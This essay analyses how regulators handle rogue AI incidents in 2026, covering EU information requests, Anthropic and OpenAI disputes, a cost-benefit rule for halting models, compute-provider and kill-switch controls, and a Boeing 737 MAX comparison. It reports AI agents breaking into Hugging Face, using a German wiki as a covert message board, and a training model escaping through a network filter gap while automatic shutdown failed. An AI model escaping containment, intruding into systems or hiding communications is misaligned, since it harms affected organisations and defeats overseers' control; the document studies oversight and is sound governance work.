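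The Commission kept the recipients' names secret. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the letters simple requests for information and said dialogue continued with all the companies, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Secrecy spares companies embarrassment when they have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents rivals from learning who answered badly, so the requests probably had little of the effect that publicity had on American workplaces.

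On 9 November, eleven weeks after the first letters, Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the safety questions and that the AI Office was analysing their replies, according to ECO. The Commission has not announced any fines for missing or misleading replies, or any compulsory model evaluations. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

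### When did Brussels learn of the incidents?

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had carried out break-ins. The next day, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

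In November, however, Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Both statements can be true, because the officials in July were talking about two disclosures, while Virkkunen was talking about several months of incidents and said that other companies had had them too.

A later case is harder to judge. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a German-language wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks.

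The dates matter because a late report could be one of the easier breaches to prove. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says companies that have signed the Code of Practice have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But nobody has shown that the agents stole anything from the wiki or did measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied.

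OpenAI could also argue that it had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in. It said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, and The Next Web points out that the Act's safety duties apply once a model is on the market. The exemption for research and testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to MLex (2026), but it is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes from a contained test into real systems. The Commission could argue that the escape turned the exercise into a real-world test. Some lawmakers and lawyers have asked whether the Act needs updating.

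### From voluntary documents to formal questions

On 11 September, speaking for the Commission about the incidents, Regnier told reporters that it was high time for developers "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission did not set a deadline or list changes the companies had to make.

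OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. This fits the European Commission's stated plan to use its formal powers when dialogue falls short.

The date of the Commission's first formal questions about the incidents themselves is less clear. Bloomberg dates them to October, while Virkkunen said that specific questions about the incidents went out on 6 November, so there were probably at least two rounds. If the companies had voluntarily supplied a full list of incidents in August, the Commission would not have needed to ask for one in November.

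Both companies replied despite the warning about recalls, and on 6 December *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their answers. ENISA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, the day before the warning. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' replies became more guarded afterwards.

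Another of Virkkunen's remarks may discourage frankness more than the warning did. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her as saying that talk of extreme danger could be partly marketing, but that a company should not put a system it calls very dangerous on the market. This is reasonable advice about releasing models, but a developer could also respond by describing its next model's risks in milder language.

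California moved faster. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI about ten weeks after the company admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, and sued it seven weeks later. By then the two sides disagreed even about whether OpenAI had cooperated.

Suing early can help authorities get information. If the case goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath. Mondaq notes that the AI Office can interview people when it inspects certain AI systems. Its information requests about models, however, cover only documents and written answers. But a lawsuit also gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to review everything the company sends to any government, including its answers to Brussels. It is not yet clear whether California will learn more by suing than the Commission will by asking again.

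### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a severe measure designed mainly to keep suppliers that an enemy could sabotage out of military systems. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had refused to accept such limits. The dispute involved no safety duty, and the company was the one asking for restrictions on its models, so the case provides little evidence of how developers respond when an authority enforces a safety law.

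The Pentagon's action against Anthropic shows how such a power can favour a competitor. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's first announcement against Anthropic. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but on terms that the Pentagon accepted.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts and won in one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Safety laws expect developers to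 repair faulty safeguards or cut off dangerous users, which requires some of the same ability.

Anthropic continued to cooperate with the rest of the government despite the dispute. In June the company made security commitments to the Department of Commerce, though two of its models were under an export order at the time. It signed the White House Accord four days after losing in the appeals court, and two weeks later asked the full court to rehear the case.

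## When should a regulator that may be wrong order a halt?

The June 2026 export order took two Anthropic models offline over a weakness that officials thought serious and Anthropic thought minor. A regulator may act too late if it waits until nobody disputes a danger, but if it halts every doubtful model, most of the models it halts will be safe. Whether it should order a halt depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous, and on how much harm would come from halting a safe model or leaving a dangerous one running.

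### A simple rule

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Let H be the net benefit of halting a dangerous model, which is the harm avoided minus the cost of the halt. Let C be the cost of halting a safe model, such as lost sales and lost benefits to users. On average, a halt gains pH and loses (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

p > C/(H + C)

If H is €200 billion and C is €2 billion, the threshold is 2/202, or about 1%. It is this low because leaving a dangerous model in use costs a hundred times as much as halting a safe one.

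A mistaken halt may also make developers less candid and so cause the regulator to miss dangers in later models. If this adds €8 billion to C, the threshold rises to 10/210, or about 4.8%. The regulator should then not halt a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous, although it would have done so under the first calculation.

Even when a regulator follows this rule perfectly, the models it halts will usually be safe. Suppose it halts 20 models, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous. On average, 19 are safe, and halting them costs €190 billion. Halting the dangerous one saves €200 billion, so the policy saves €10 billion overall. But the public sees the business that the 19 companies lost and not the disaster that was prevented, so officials who expect blame for visible mistakes will halt too rarely.

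The rule stops being useful when H is enormous. If H were €100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the threshold would be about 0.01%. No existing test can show that a frontier model is that safe, so the regulator would have to halt every frontier model. For dangers on this scale, the regulator needs a further condition, such as evidence of a specific way the model could cause the harm.

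### Why people disagree about p and H

Nobody can check estimates of p against past outcomes, as weather forecasters do with their chances of rain, because there have been no AI disasters on this scale to count. Even the developers reach different conclusions. OpenAI announced a partial pause in August 2026, days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made one unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The two companies were judging different models, so both may have been right, but an outsider could not easily tell.

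H depends on how much harm the halt would prevent. Anthropic said that other companies' models had the same weaknesses that worried officials in June, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). If so, attackers could switch to those models. If half the harm would happen despite the halt, H falls to €100 billion, and with C at €10 billion the threshold rises to about 9%.

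Halting a dangerous model can also stop people from using it for valuable work. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that allied governments lost access to Mythos while they were using it to find security flaws in critical systems. A French presidential candidate responded that a nation dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight".

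Disagreement about p matters only if the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The regulator can order a halt without settling who is right if the estimates range from 10% to 50%, but it has good reason to look for more evidence if they range from 1% to 20%.

### What waiting for evidence is worth

Suppose p is 3%, H is €200 billion and C is €10 billion, so a halt is not yet worthwhile. A two-week test would flag 80% of dangerous models, but also 10% of safe ones. If the model failed, p would rise to about 20% and the regulator should halt it. If it passed, p would fall to about 0.7%.

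The test has a 2.4% chance of catching a dangerous model, which gives an expected benefit of €4.8 billion. It also has a 9.7% chance of leading the regulator to halt a safe one, which gives an expected cost of about €1 billion. The test is therefore worth about €3.8 billion, before counting any harm during the two weeks.

If p were 40% instead, the same test could not change the decision. Even after a pass, p would be about 13%, well above the threshold, so the regulator should order the halt immediately.

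The regulator can also halt the model for just the two weeks it takes to run the test. Suppose a tenth of the harm would occur during those two weeks, and a halt of that length costs €500 million if the model is safe. The short halt is worthwhile if p exceeds 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%. If p is 3%, the regulator should therefore order a short halt but not a lasting one.

The case for a short halt is strongest just before a developer publishes a model's weights. Nobody can recall the copies once they are public, so waiting could forfeit the whole €200 billion, which lowers the threshold for ordering a halt to about 0.25%.

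### What should the order stop?

A regulator can stop a company from selling a model, using it internally, training it further or offering one of its capabilities.

| Order | What can continue | When it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sales in one market | Internal use, training, sales elsewhere | Customers in that market are misusing the model |
| Stop internal use | Sales of other models | The model may escape or sabotage the company's work |
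| Stop further training | Use of existing versions | The danger grows as the model becomes more capable |
| Disable one capability | Everything else | The danger is confined to one field, such as biology |

Withdrawing a model from one market only changes who may send requests to the company's servers, which are often on another continent. Someone abroad could still use the model to attack a European hospital, a thief could steal it, or it could escape during the company's own research. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate the risk. A ban on sales would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test environment.

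A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own computers without contacting the developer, and can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

An order can also stop more than officials intended. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it could not block them alone at short notice, so it shut out everyone. Two weeks later, Commerce let selected partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. If officials had first asked what Anthropic could block, they might have started with a narrower order like this one.

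Disabling one capability works only if the company can separate it from the rest. According to *AI 173 AI Pauses*, officials wanted Anthropic to stop Fable from repairing security flaws in users' code, because a user could work out from the repair how to exploit the flaw. The post argues that this was impossible, since a model that can write secure code can also find the holes in insecure code. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. The two sides could therefore agree on something short of a complete fix.

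A narrow order, where possible, is often the better choice. Suppose disabling one capability prevents 80% of the €200 billion harm at a tenth of the €10 billion cost. That order is worthwhile once p exceeds 1/161, or about 0.6%. A full halt would prevent another €40 billion of harm but cost another €9 billion, so it is better than the narrow order only if p exceeds 9/49, or about 18%.

### OpenAI's pauses

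OpenAI halted parts of its own research twice in 2026, and its accounts suggest what a halt order would have to specify. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored code execution in a more limited form and then decided job by job what could restart.

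OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run and many jobs involving its upcoming model Astra were still on hold. An order to "stop training Astra" would have left it unclear whether OpenAI could still test the model. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. A regulator should likewise exempt this work from a halt, because the halt can't end until it is done.

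The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in a network filter and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand.

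OpenAI abandoned that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept working. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarizes OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

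OpenAI had set itself two conditions for restarting, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack the system again to look for others. These are sensible conditions, but OpenAI also decided whether it had met them. A regulator that ordered such a halt would need someone independent to check whether the developer had met its conditions.

OpenAI's reason for stopping could also trigger a halt order. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the escape proved this wrong, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). If a law required a developer to stop whenever a key assumption in its safety case failed, officials would not have to estimate p. Some companies have already made similar commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists promises to halt development if a dangerous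 capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

OpenAI also has a rule for stopping single jobs. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing one job causes little disruption, so it makes sense to do so on weak evidence.

Pausing all frontier training costs more. OpenAI said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers applied similar standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its instructions, and released a successor nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior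 Release* (2026). Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks and also called its delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

A regulator could remove the competitive disadvantage by halting similar work at every developer. But that would probably halt more safe models, which would raise C. If it halted only the developer that reported an escape, other developers would have a reason not to report theirs.

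### Compute providers

A developer might ignore a halt order, or its own shutdown system might fail. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and several developers rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which can switch off the machines without the developer's consent. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that these providers keep records on their largest customers, help verify what those customers are doing, and in some cases enforce the rules.

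A compute provider's records may be more useful to a regulator than its ability to switch off a developer's chips. Hiding a memo is easier for a developer than hiding from its provider that it has used 50,000 chips for two months. However, the provider usually can't see what the chips are computing, so it may be unable to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. Switching off all the developer's chips would also cut off customers who use its safe models.

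Some developers, including Google and Meta, own much of their computing, so the regulator would be asking them to enforce the order against themselves. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a thief with a copy of the weights could rent enough of them from a small provider no regulator was watching.

Compute providers may also have interests of their own. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic, owns part of the company and builds competing models. Amazon's chief executive raised the concerns behind the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Just Security. The concerns may have been justified, but a provider should need an order from a regulator or court before cutting off a customer on safety grounds.

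A switch inside the developer's systems can be much more precise. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one that the company introduced in November. Every research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue, as Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Once someone cancels the permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If the Control Room system fails, it blocks all requests. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

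A regulator could order a developer to use such a system to stop specific jobs and to hand over the logs as proof. The compute provider would need to act only if the developer refused or the system failed.

### An official or a judge?

An official can act faster than a court. In June, Anthropic disabled both models the same day Commerce sent its letter. But an American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, and the order can last up to 14 days before any extension. Most of the delay would come from preparing the evidence, especially if the government had not already tested the model.

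The bigger difference may be how much proof each requires. American courts normally grant an injunction before trial only if irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. Suppose p is 30%, H is €200 billion and C is €10 billion. A halt would be worth €53 billion on average, but a judge who required the danger to be more likely than not would refuse to order it. The rule gives a 50% threshold only if halting a safe model costs as much as leaving a dangerous one in use.

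Legislators can avoid this by changing what the government has to prove. They could ask the judge to decide whether the evidence shows at least a 5% risk of disaster, instead of whether a disaster is likely. Anthropic's proposal, which would send the decision to a federal judge, refers to a "risk" of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The bill would need to specify how large that risk must be, or judges would choose different thresholds.

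Officials and judges may not understand the model. A regulator can hire engineers, while a judge has to choose between experts paid by each side, and the developer can usually afford more of them. But a court hearing forces the government to answer the developer's objections. Before the June halt, no judge had heard Anthropic's argument that its models were no riskier than others already on sale. If the criticism in *AI 173 AI Pauses* is right, a hearing might also have revealed that officials were demanding an impossible fix.

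Courts protect better against abuse, as long as they get involved early. Commerce did not publish the June order, its reasons or its legal basis, which led some people to suspect the government of singling out Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Just Security. The legal basis was also questionable. Commerce treated access to a model over the internet as an export, although three of its own advisory opinions had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown. Congress was considering a bill that would give Commerce this power.

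An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. But the restrictions lasted only 18 days, less time than most lawsuits take. A later ruling could discourage officials from imposing similar restrictions, though it couldn't restore the lost access. Anthropic did not object to halts in principle. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

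Under the decision rule, an official can reasonably order a halt of a few days on limited evidence, because C is low. A halt of several months has a much higher C and leaves time for a hearing, so a judge should have to approve it on stronger evidence. ARI's blueprint, with its 72-hour limit, roughly follows this pattern. The European Commission can order interim measures without going to court and without a fixed time limit, so a developer that thinks a halt has gone on too long has to sue.

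### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has halted a product too late and has lifted a restriction in steps. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Many FAA officials did not understand how strongly new flight-control software could push the plane's nose down, partly because Boeing had not told them. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

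After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, and the second crash happened about three months later. Even then, China and the EU grounded the plane before the FAA did. The FAA then kept it grounded for 20 months.

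In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in mid-air. This time the FAA imposed a partial order, limiting Boeing's production of the plane to 38 a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and to 47 in May 2026, each time after inspectors reviewed the production lines. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that Boeing tested whether its system could handle the faster rate before the final review for the second increase. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) report in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that in November 2026 Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from a new production line.

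The FAA has also been cautious about delegating work to Boeing again. Since 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency have alternated weeks issuing the certificates that confirm individual planes are safe to fly, but only for some 737 MAX and 787 planes, according to the FAA (2025). When the agency approved a new version, the MAX-7, in August 2026, it had carried out or directly reviewed much of the critical safety work itself, according to the FAA (2026).

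It is hard to tell how much the production limit achieved. Boeing built far fewer than the 38 planes a month it was allowed in 2024 because of investigations and a strike, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025). For much of that year, therefore, the limit was not slowing production.

An AI regulator could similarly limit how many agents a developer runs at once, or how much computing power it uses for its next training run, and raise the limit after each successful review. Limiting the number of customers would be less useful against the worst dangers. A factory that builds half as many planes puts roughly half as many faulty ones into the air, but a single customer could be enough to turn a model into a weapon. The regulator would also have to control who the customers were.
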